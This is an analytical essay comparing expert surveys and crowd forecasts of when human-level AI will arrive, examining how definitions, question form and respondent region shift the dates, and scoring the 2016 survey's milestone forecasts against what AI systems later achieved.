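Definitions differ most obviously in how much human work the machine must do. Müller and Bostrom, who polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013, asked about "most human professions" and later regretted leaving "most" undefined. The phrase could mean most of the professions that exist, or the professions that most people work in. The two readings could set very different thresholds, because a few common jobs, such as driving and shop work, employ many people.

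*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) used percentages instead. Its survey, conducted at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about "almost all" economically relevant tasks, defined as more than 90%.

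The machine must also match some standard of human performance. Müller and Bostrom used "a typical human", and one expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. The phrase sets a poor standard for skilled work, since a typical person can't do surgery. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about machines better than "the median human paid to do that task."

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a much higher standard in a March 2016 poll. He asked 80 fellows of a leading AI association about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later than that, and 25% said never.

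The AI Impacts definition of HLMI adds a condition about cost. A machine that cleaned offices as well as a person for $1,000 an hour would count towards Müller and Bostrom's definition but not towards HLMI. Physical work counts in all of these surveys, because tasks and professions include cleaning and plumbing.

Walsh, an AI researcher, reused Müller and Bostrom's definition in early 2017 to survey three new groups. The table compares the surveys up to 2019. For the 2016 survey, it gives the median answer to the fixed-probabilities form of the question, because Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues all used that form.

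| Survey | Year | Who answered | What the machine must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 survey | 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2057 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
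| Walsh | 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | Same | 2065 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 548 readers of a news website | Same | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Same | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 289 machine learning researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
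| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

### Easier definitions with later dates

Grace and colleagues deliberately made the 2016 definition stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, and their date was 17 years later. This fits the rule that stricter definitions produce later dates, but differences in who was surveyed may explain part of the gap. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with human-level abilities across the board. That group's median date was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. One of those three groups consisted of highly cited AI researchers, and the 2016 survey's date was only seven years later than theirs.

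Walsh's results are an exception to the rule, because his AI and robotics researchers had the easier definition but gave dates four and eight years later than the 2016 survey's. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical person long before it did every task better and more cheaply, so Walsh's respondents should have given earlier dates if they shared the machine learning researchers' views. Despite this difference between the questions, Grace and colleagues called his "almost identical" to theirs and took the similar dates as a sign that their result also held outside machine learning.

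The researchers Walsh surveyed may have been more cautious about AI, or they may have paid little attention to the exact definition. The order of his questions could also have mattered. Before estimating when HLMI would arrive, all respondents judged whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades, and thinking about particular jobs may lead people to give later dates. But the news readers judged the same list and still answered 2039.

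The four-year difference is also too small to mean much, given how Walsh collected the dates. Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and he estimated the medians by interpolation. Both medians, 2061 and 2065, fall between the options 2050 and 2075.

Zhang and colleagues also used an easier definition and did not get an earlier date. Unlike Grace and colleagues, they pooled forecasts by taking the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter across respondents and drawing a single gamma curve from the two. With this method, the 2016 answers give a date of 2058 instead of 2061. Their own respondents' date was 2060, and they concluded that opinion had been stable.

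But the definition had become easier to meet in the meantime, so researchers whose views hadn't changed should have given an earlier date. The apparent stability could hide a move towards later dates.

Zhang and colleagues asked the 49 people from the 2016 survey about HLMI in the original words, which allows a rough check. Their forecast became 14 years later, moving from 2062 to 2076, while the new respondents' forecast was only two years later than the 2016 survey's. If both groups had grown equally cautious, the easier definition would have made the new respondents' forecast about 12 years earlier. The rule predicts a change in that direction, but the 14-year change wasn't statistically significant, so the 12-year estimate could easily be noise.

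The definitions in Gruetzemacher's and Zhang's surveys are nearly the same at the 90% level. The surveys took place about a year apart, and both included people from the International Conference on Machine Learning. But their forecast dates, 2043 and 2060, are 17 years apart.

Much of that difference probably comes from the form of the question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities form, while Zhang and colleagues used both. In Zhang's regression, the fixed-probabilities form lowered the logarithm of the waiting time by 0.57. This makes the wait 43% shorter, because e^(−0.57) is about 0.57. The paper incorrectly describes it as 57% shorter.

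If the combined wait of 41 years lies midway between the two question forms on a logarithmic scale, the fixed-probabilities wait would be 41 × √0.57, or about 31 years, which gives a date of 2050. Question form would then account for 10 of the 17 years, without any difference in the definition or in anyone's beliefs about AI.

### How much depends on who answers

In the 2016 survey, forecasts differed more between regions than between any two surveys in the table. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia had a pooled HLMI forecast of 30 years (2046), compared with 74 years (2090) for those who had been undergraduates in North America. All respondents used the same definition, and the two groups were similar in size (68 and 64 people).

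The regional gap was small for jobs that seemed close to automation and much larger for distant goals. The figures are from Grace and colleagues, in years from 2016:

| Event | Asia | North America | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 44 |
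| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 |

A survey with more Asian graduates would therefore probably report an earlier date for HLMI even if nobody's opinion had changed. But region doesn't explain the difference between HLMI and full automation of labor, since both groups put full automation more than 70 years after HLMI.

The cause of the regional gap is unclear. Many of the Asian graduates had since moved elsewhere to study or work, so their current surroundings can't be the whole explanation. In the 2019 survey, Asian graduates again gave earlier dates than North American ones, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded where people lived rather than where they had studied, and found that residents of Asia gave somewhat later dates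 than residents of North America.

Forecasts also varied with professional interests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at two general conferences and one on human-level AI. For the 90% and 99% definitions, attendees of the human-level AI conference gave waits about half as long as the others did, after adjusting for job, region and gender. Raising the requirement from 90% to 99% of tasks made a difference of about the same size, doubling the median wait among all respondents from 25 years to 50.

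People with a special interest in AGI may also be more willing to answer. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 65% of the AGI conference attendees replied, compared with 29% of the highly cited researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly notes that expert surveys in general may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Members of the public in Walsh's survey expected HLMI to arrive more than 20 years earlier than the experts did. They had reached the survey through a news article about a computer that had just beaten top poker players, which may have led them to give earlier dates.

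### One crowd, several definitions

When the same people answer for several definitions, differences in region and profession can't explain why their forecasts vary between definitions. An early example is a survey by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel at an AGI conference in 2009. According to Müller and Bostrom, its 21 respondents gave a 50% chance of an AI that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, one that could pass the Turing test by 2040, and one that could do Nobel-level research by 2045. In the Turing test, a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

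The dates are in a sensible order, but the intervals between them are surprising. The respondents allowed 10 years between the school exam and the Turing test, and only five more for a Nobel Prize. Perhaps they thought the Turing test already required most of human intelligence.

The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues was larger and varied the definition more systematically. It also distinguished narrow systems from a broad system. Narrow systems are each built for one kind of task and do all the tasks collectively, while a broad system does them all with a single algorithm. A broad system should come no earlier than a set of narrow ones, because it would do everything they do.

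| Share of paid tasks | Type of system | Median years to a 50% chance | People who thought it might never happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | Narrow | 25 | 6 |
| 90% | Broad | 32.5 | 8 |
| 99% | Narrow | 50 | 15 |
| 99% | Broad | 50 | 15 |

The forecast times increase with the share of tasks, and at the 90% level they are longer for broad systems than for narrow ones. At 99%, the median is 50 years for both, possibly because 50 is a round number. The combined probability curves, which use more of each person's answers, give about 50 years for narrow systems and 56 for broad ones.

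The team had to exclude answers of "never" from its calculations. More people answered "never" for 99% than for 50%, so including them would have made the difference between the dates slightly larger.

Everyone saw the questions in ascending order, from 50% to 99% of tasks. Someone who has just written "25 years" for 90% can easily see that the answer for 99% shouldn't be lower. The results therefore show how people think the date should change with the definition when they can compare versions. If each person had seen only one version, the answers might not have varied as consistently with the definition, and the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor suggest that they wouldn't have.

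### Metaculus's two AGI questions

On Metaculus, two long-running questions ask when AGI will arrive, and each defines it by a list of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is the easier one. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
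- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms with less than 100 hours of play

For the harder question, about the first "general AI system", the tests are:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and can send images and audio as well as text
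- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems typical of job interviews, on the first attempt

Both questions rule out a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in a game.

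On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was 23 August 2028 for the easier question, which about 1,800 people had answered, and October 2032 for the harder one, which about 1,900 had answered. The harder definition added about four years, tripling the wait from 25 months to 75.

Each date is a forecast of when the last item on its list will be achieved. Language models already do well on written exams and programming problems, so many forecasters answering the harder question are probably basing their dates on the robot model-car task or the long Turing test. If so, removing the robot task could make the date years earlier, while removing the exam questions might hardly change it. The two medians aren't enough to check this, but a third question without the robot task would test it.

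Strictly, the rule about definitions doesn't apply here, because the harder list doesn't contain the easier one. A system could build the Ferrari and pass the long Turing test without having played Montezuma's Revenge. It could very probably learn the game, but someone would have to test that.

Both questions also ask when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the dates include any delay before someone runs the tests. The rules shorten this delay by also accepting a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of a three-person committee.

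The two crowds overlap but aren't identical, since people choose which questions to answer. They can also revise their forecasts at any time. When 1,516 people had answered the easier question, its median was November 2027, nine months earlier than the July 2026 median. The crowd then gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by December 2025 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2032. Those dates are six and a half years apart, which is longer than the gap between the two questions' medians.

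Neither list covers jobs or costs. A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to run a shop or do an electrician's work, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, expect Metaculus's general AI in 2032 and HLMI decades later.

### Forecasts made since 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute put an AGI question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026. The panel's experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The Institute reported the panel's results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), along with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

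| Forecast | When made | What the machine must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | Four tests, none of them with a robot | August 2028 |
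| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | Four tests, including one with a robot | October 2032 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would happen in about 2062 if the conditional chance rose in a straight line from 50% in 2050 to 100% in 2100. Forecasters usually put less and less probability on later years, so the true date is probably somewhat earlier. This calculation is only approximate because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

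The question also asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which they might not do until some time after it is built. A summary can easily lose this distinction. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, thanked the Institute for correcting a report that had presented a different forecast of panelists' opinions as a plain probability.

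The 2024 survey's date for HLMI is at least eight years earlier than the panel's, although HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The panel answered more than a year later, after further rapid progress in AI, so timing doesn't explain the gap. The respondents' professions might explain it, because the 2024 survey included only people who had published at any of six AI venues, with no special effort to include economists. But the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, as Portfolio reports.

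The panel's question was about occupations, however, so full automation of labor may be the better comparison. The 2024 survey's date for that was 2098. The panel's goal is easier because it leaves out physical jobs, and its date is decades earlier, so in this comparison the panel follows the rule. Whether the panel counts as an exception therefore depends on which of the 2024 survey's two nearly equivalent definitions it is compared with.

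## What became of the dated milestones

Most forecast dates for human-level AI still lie ahead, so nobody can score them yet, but the 2016 survey's 32 milestones had much nearer dates. Patrick Levermore graded all of them in February 2023, and Scott Alexander graded them again that June. Both thought the researchers had forecast well. But Alexander also found that the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions, had produced future dates for things machines could already do.

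### Ten milestones reached, about nine expected

Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the first date in the fixed-years question was still three years away. An outsider can't see what a lab could have built within a year, so he judged whether a milestone was "feasible" by looking for public results and allowing a year for the work. He evaluated each forecast at 5.5 years after the survey, which gave a lab that could reach the milestone at that point until February 2023 to show it.

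He judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He estimated from the median answers that the researchers had expected about 9. Drawing straight lines between the medians gives 9.2, which supports his estimate.

A group can get the total right and still be wrong about most of the individual milestones, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The researchers gave the poker milestone a 90% chance and machines reached it, which adds only 0.01 before averaging. They gave a 10% chance to a machine that explains its moves in a game, and machines reached that milestone too, which adds 0.81. Perfect forecasts score 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the researchers scored 0.21.

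Levermore used the median forecasts without interpolating between them. If the median answers were 10% at 5 years and 50% at 10 years, he counted the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. This gave 24 milestones a forecast of 10%, seven a forecast of 50% and one a forecast of 90%. Most of the score comes from six milestones that machines reached despite a forecast of 10%. Nearly all six involved language or code.

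Levermore thought his rounding penalised the researchers unfairly. He also found that moving all their dates earlier or later by the same factor would have made their score worse. The table gives the scores from both versions of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the second of which is Levermore (2023). The last column shows the scores calculated with straight lines between the medians instead of rounding.

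| Change to every date | First version | Second version | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The two versions give different unshifted scores, but Levermore's table of outcomes gives 0.21. His rounding made the researchers' dates look more accurate than they were. For five milestones, the researchers gave a 50% chance within 5 or 5.5 years, so under this rounding even a small delay dropped all five from 50% to 10%. With straight-line interpolation instead of rounding, moving every date by a factor of 1.2 hardly changes the score. The forecasts were about right on average, but the scores can't show that they were right to within a year or two.

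The forecasts were also not much help in picking which milestones would come first. Someone who gave each of the 32 milestones a 28% chance would have expected the same total of nine and scored 0.22. The median 50% date was 10 years both for the ten milestones that machines had reached and for the 22 that they hadn't. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random raises the score to 0.27, averaged over all possible shuffles, so the researchers knew something about the order, but not much. Levermore was more impressed because his single shuffle raised the score to 0.31.

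### Poker in 2027

In Asterisk, Alexander compared the 50% date for each milestone with the year when machines reached it. He counted six milestones reached earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected and six that were late, and called the forecasts "just right." By the dates in his table, at least seven were late. Machines learned to sort long lists and answer factoid questions about a year after the forecast dates, and the dates for phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and learning Atari games in 20 minutes had passed without success.

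Alexander also wrote that the truth had fallen outside the researchers' 90% confidence interval only once, on Angry Birds, where no machine had beaten the best players. But the survey's 10% and 90% dates mark an 80% interval. By June 2023 only three of the 90% dates had arrived, those for Angry Birds, poker and grouping images into new classes, and one miss out of three is too little evidence to judge the forecasters.

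The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August of that year, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Alexander found nine milestones that came earlier than its 738 respondents had forecast, and none that came late:

| Milestone | Reached | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images into new classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
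| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer factoid questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

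When Alexander was writing in 2023, no milestone could yet have missed its forecast date, because the earliest 50% date in the 2022 answers was 2024, for Angry Birds. Grading the forecasts that soon could only identify dates that were too late. The nine early milestones are still informative, because respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

Alexander's two tables also use different standards. The first counts machines as able to transcribe accented speech and to reconstruct a filmed scene from a new angle, while the second doesn't. By the first table's standard, eleven of the 2022 forecasts were too slow. Applying the second table's standard to the 2016 forecasts reduces the number that were too slow from six to four, which makes the 2016 researchers look somewhat too optimistic.

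Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the 2022 survey went out. Grace and colleagues had kept every milestone from 2016, whether or not they thought machines had reached it. One of the three was poker, which respondents forecast was still five years away. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, and Alexander reports that all three judges thought this was enough to meet the milestone.

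### Ignorance, suspicion or a stricter standard

Many respondents may not have known about Pluribus. Each person got four randomly chosen milestones, and someone who works on image recognition has no professional reason to follow poker programs. This explanation is less convincing for the Python code and image classification milestones, which are close to many machine learning researchers' daily work.

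Alexander also considers whether the milestones that had already been reached worked as trick questions. Asking when something will be possible implies that it isn't possible yet, so a respondent who thinks it already is may suspect that they have misread the question. AI Impacts asked for "current best guesses" but didn't warn respondents that some of the tasks might already be feasible, though a few people did answer zero years.

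To test this, Alexander looked at five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after the survey closed, so respondents had no reason to find these questions odd, but they still gave dates four to ten years away. The tasks already met the survey's definition of feasible when people answered, since a leading lab was months from a working system. Suspicion of a trick can't explain these dates, though it may have added a few years to the date for poker. A future survey could measure the effect by offering an "already feasible" box to a random half of the respondents.

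But the test assumes that ChatGPT reached the five milestones, and their wording leaves room for doubt. For factoid questions, the machine has to beat an expert with internet access, and it has to do so "having found the answers on the internet." The first ChatGPT couldn't search the internet, and it often made mistakes. The milestone for explaining a machine's moves was easier to meet, because it requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman" but doesn't require the explanation to be true.

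A strict reader could object to the poker result too. Pluribus beat strong players over many hands, whereas the World Series is a tournament with thousands of entrants that no player can be sure of winning. If the researchers read the questions more strictly than the judges did, some of their forecasts were too late by less than the table shows. A strict reading hardly justifies the 2027 date for poker, though, because the question only required a machine to play "well enough" to win, and a program that beats champions presumably does.

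### Always five or ten years away

Alexander's own explanation is that people with no real forecast choose a number of years that conveys how hard a task seems. He compares this to Platt's law, the observation that people always forecast human-level AI to be about 30 years away. A person who says "six years" for any moderately hard task will name 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If machines first manage the task in 2023, the earlier answer will look much more accurate than the later one, although both came from the same habit.

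The median milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Every date would have moved six years later if everyone had given the same number of years from now in both surveys, and no date would have moved if everyone had a firm date in mind and learned nothing new. Alexander describes the actual shift as about halfway between the two.

Most milestones moved by about one year or about six, and few by about three, because people answer in round numbers. For eight milestones, including building LEGO sets and imitating Taylor Swift, the typical answer went from 10 years to 5, which moved the date from 2026 to 2027. For five others, including the 5 km race, it stayed at exactly 5 or exactly 10, which moved the date by six years. The respondents therefore seem to have noticed progress on some tasks and not on others, but someone who chooses between "5" and "10" can't express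 that a task has come two years closer.

The habit of always naming the same distance doesn't explain the answers for the hardest milestones. Between the two surveys, the forecast date moved 29 years earlier for publishable theorems, 24 years earlier for the Putnam competition, and 14 years earlier for a bestseller. The habit also doesn't explain the 2023 answers. It would have made dates a year later than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that they moved a year earlier on average. The distance to HLMI has also shrunk in every round of the survey. Constant distance explains well how researchers dated moderately hard tasks in 2022, before ChatGPT, but many of them changed their answers after it came out.

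### Whether Agent57 mastered Atari

Several of the grades depend on how a judge reads a single clause. In 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at all 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark. The 2016 survey had asked about a machine that could "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, went through this wording to check whether Agent57's result met it.

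Grace first checked where the human baseline came from. For at least 49 of the games, it came from a professional tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. She found higher scores online for a few of the games, so the tester was probably not a top player, but the question doesn't require one.

The clause "no game-specific knowledge" is vaguer. A program that learns by playing a game acquires knowledge of that game, so the clause presumably excludes only knowledge that programmers put in. Grace thought Agent57 met this condition under its likely meanings, though she said she didn't know the technical details well.

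The clause "all Atari games" is the hardest to satisfy, since there are hundreds of them. The researchers who built the benchmark had chosen 50 of its games at random from 123 that met their conditions. A program that wins at 50 random games can probably win at most of the others, but not necessarily all. If it couldn't win at five of the 123, there would still be about a 7% chance that the sample missed all five. Developers had also spent eight years improving their programs on the benchmark's games, so their methods may have suited those games better than the rest. Grace thought a well-resourced lab could close any remaining gap within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires.

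She concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. If so, it came early, because the respondents who gave a year had put only a 10% chance on it by 2021. Both Levermore and Alexander still marked it as not reached in 2023. Alexander's table labels the milestone "Beat the best human Atari players", a standard Agent57 might well not meet, given the higher scores Grace found online. His label for laundry also says "the best humans", although the survey asked about the median employee of a clothing store. These labels may only be shorthand, but anyone who grades by them will mark some milestones as unreached even though machines have met the question's terms.

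If Levermore had counted Atari as reached, the researchers' Brier score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. A yes-or-no table also cannot record a probability, such as Grace's verdict.

### The history essay

Levermore marked the high-school essay as not reached in February 2023. Alexander marked it as reached in 2023 and treated it as the 2016 researchers' most impressive success, because they had given it a 50% chance by exactly that year.

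To meet the milestone, an AI must write an essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors." In 2016, plagiarism detectors compared an essay with existing documents, so a newly generated essay would usually pass. By 2023, schools were also using software that tried to recognise text written by AI. Including these newer detectors makes the test much harder than the respondents probably had in mind. Judges may also disagree about what counts as "high grades", since an essay that gets an A at one school may get a B at another. Or the two gradings may differ just because OpenAI released GPT-4, which wrote considerably better than the first ChatGPT, between them.

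The researchers' fairly good record depends on two debatable judgements out of 32. If the essay and Atari were both counted as reached, their score would be 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

The essay forecast was also less impressive than it seems, because only about half the people asked about essays made it. The other half got the fixed-years question, which asked for probabilities instead of dates. They gave the essay a 25% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2036, and thought it would take about 13 years longer than the people who gave dates did. Alexander credits the forecast to "this panel of 352 experts," but at most a few dozen people considered each milestone.

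### Nine milestones against their wording

Neither Levermore nor Alexander counted any of the following nine milestones as reached in 2023. The forecasts are median answers from AI Impacts, except those from 2022, which are from Asterisk.

| Milestone | What the wording requires | 50% date, 2016 | Chance by 2026, 2016 | 50% date, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Match the best human entrants | 2051 | 5% | 2027 |
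| Publishable theorems | Routinely find and prove them, without help, at the level of top journals | 2066 | 5% | 2037 |
| Top 40 song | A complete audio file, good enough to chart in the US | 2026 | 27.5% | 2029 |
| Bestseller | A novel or story good enough for the New York Times list | 2046 | 1% | 2032 |
| Laundry | Match the median shop employee in quality and speed | 2021 | 55% | 2027 |
| LEGO | Build any set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 2026 | 57.5% | 2027 |
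| 5 km race | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets, on two legs | 2026 | 30% | 2032 |
| StarCraft 2 | Win at least half of games against the best players, from video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | 2025 |
| Angry Birds | Beat the best players on new levels | 2020 | 90% | 2024 |

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. By 2023, machines had reached none of the three robot milestones and only one of the seven about playing games, compared with nine of the other 22.

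As with Go, the lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that the game milestones aren't feasible. Most of them add a restriction with little commercial value, such as 20 minutes of practice, or seeing only the video a human player would see. Grace thought in 2020 that machines were close to the StarCraft milestone, but the prediction hadn't been "exactly resolved as stated." Angry Birds has its own competition at an AI conference, but a large lab has little reason to spend a year on it.

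Chart success could be misleading evidence for the song and bestseller milestones. Both questions ask for work that is "good enough" to reach a chart, but charts also reflect fame and publicity. A dull song could reach the Top 40 because people were curious about its origin, and an excellent one could sell nothing because the machine that made it was unknown. A better test would be whether experienced editors or producers would choose the work over pieces that did chart, without knowing who made it.

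The robot tasks are easier to measure, but a company's video of a robot folding shirts rarely shows whether the laundry milestone has been met. Judging that requires unedited footage to show the robot's speed, a record of its failures, and tests on the range of garments a shop employee handles. The race milestone is demanding because the fastest people run 5 km in under 13 minutes. Its wording leaves unclear whether someone may steer the robot remotely or change its battery during the race.

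One of the two mathematics milestones is the Putnam competition, which sets problems with known solutions, and a machine's scores can be compared with those of the students who sat it. The other requires a machine to routinely choose theorems and prove them, so a single celebrated proof of someone else's conjecture wouldn't be enough. The 2018 paper's pooled forecasts put the Putnam milestone 33.8 years away and the theorems milestone 43.4 years away.

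Researchers had begun to predict earlier dates for the late milestones well before these gradings. Zhang and colleagues reported that the forecast for an AI-written bestseller fell from 2059 in the 2016 answers to 2034 in their 2019 survey, possibly because of new language models. The forecasts for LEGO and the Top 40 song also moved earlier. AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, so part of the change may come from the wording.

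The 2023 gradings are a poor guide to where the nine milestones stand in late 2026. Todd (2026) reviewed the preceding 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. Some of the nine have probably become feasible since Alexander wrote, but each still has to be judged on the terms in the table.

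### Scoring both forms for 2026

The first date in the fixed-years question arrived in mid-2026, so both halves of the 2016 respondents can now be scored on the same date. Ten milestones can be scored immediately because both graders had accepted them by 2023. The table shows the chance each group gave of success within ten years.

| Milestone | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Group images into new classes | 50% | over 90% |
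| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | 50% |
| Transcribe speech | 65% | 50% |
| Learn to sort long lists | 50% | 90% |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | 50% |
| Answer factoid questions | 50% | 90% |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 40% | 50% |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 30% | 50% |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 70% | over 90% |

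If "over 90%" counts as 90%, the fixed-probabilities answers have an average Brier score of 0.15 and the fixed-years answers 0.26. The comparison is unfair because every milestone in the table happened, so the group that gave higher probabilities was bound to get the lower, better score.

Across all 32 milestones, the fixed-years answers imply about 13 successes by mid-2026, and the fixed-probabilities answers imply about 18 (again with straight lines between the medians). If machines could do only the ten tasks in the table in 2026, the fixed-years group would score better, with 0.20 against 0.29 (lower is better). If they could do all 32, the fixed-probabilities group would score better, with 0.24 against 0.40.

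A few milestones could determine which form of the question produced the more accurate forecasts. The two groups disagreed most about phone banking and about learning Atari games in 20 minutes, giving each a 40% chance under one form and 90% under the other. If only these two milestones and the essay had become feasible, the two groups would be almost equally accurate. The most useful step in comparing the forms is therefore to determine carefully whether those three milestones were met.

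The fixed-years group gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition by 2026, and the fixed-probabilities group gave it about 7%. Because these forecasts are so close, they can't be used to choose between the two question forms, but they are a good test of whether the researchers expected progress to be too slow. If a leading lab could have matched the best entrants by mid-2026, both groups were badly surprised, and the wording of the question can't be the reason.

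## Expert panels and tournaments with fixed resolution rules

Scoring the Putnam forecasts requires someone to decide what a leading lab could have built by mid-2026. Forecasting tournaments try to avoid such judgements by naming a test and a date in each question and stating in advance whose figures will settle the answer. If forecasts still put milestones too late when everyone agrees on what the question meant, vague wording can't fully explain the error.

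### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, overlapping with the 2022 survey of AI researchers. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

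Four of the resolved questions were about tests of AI systems. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

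| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

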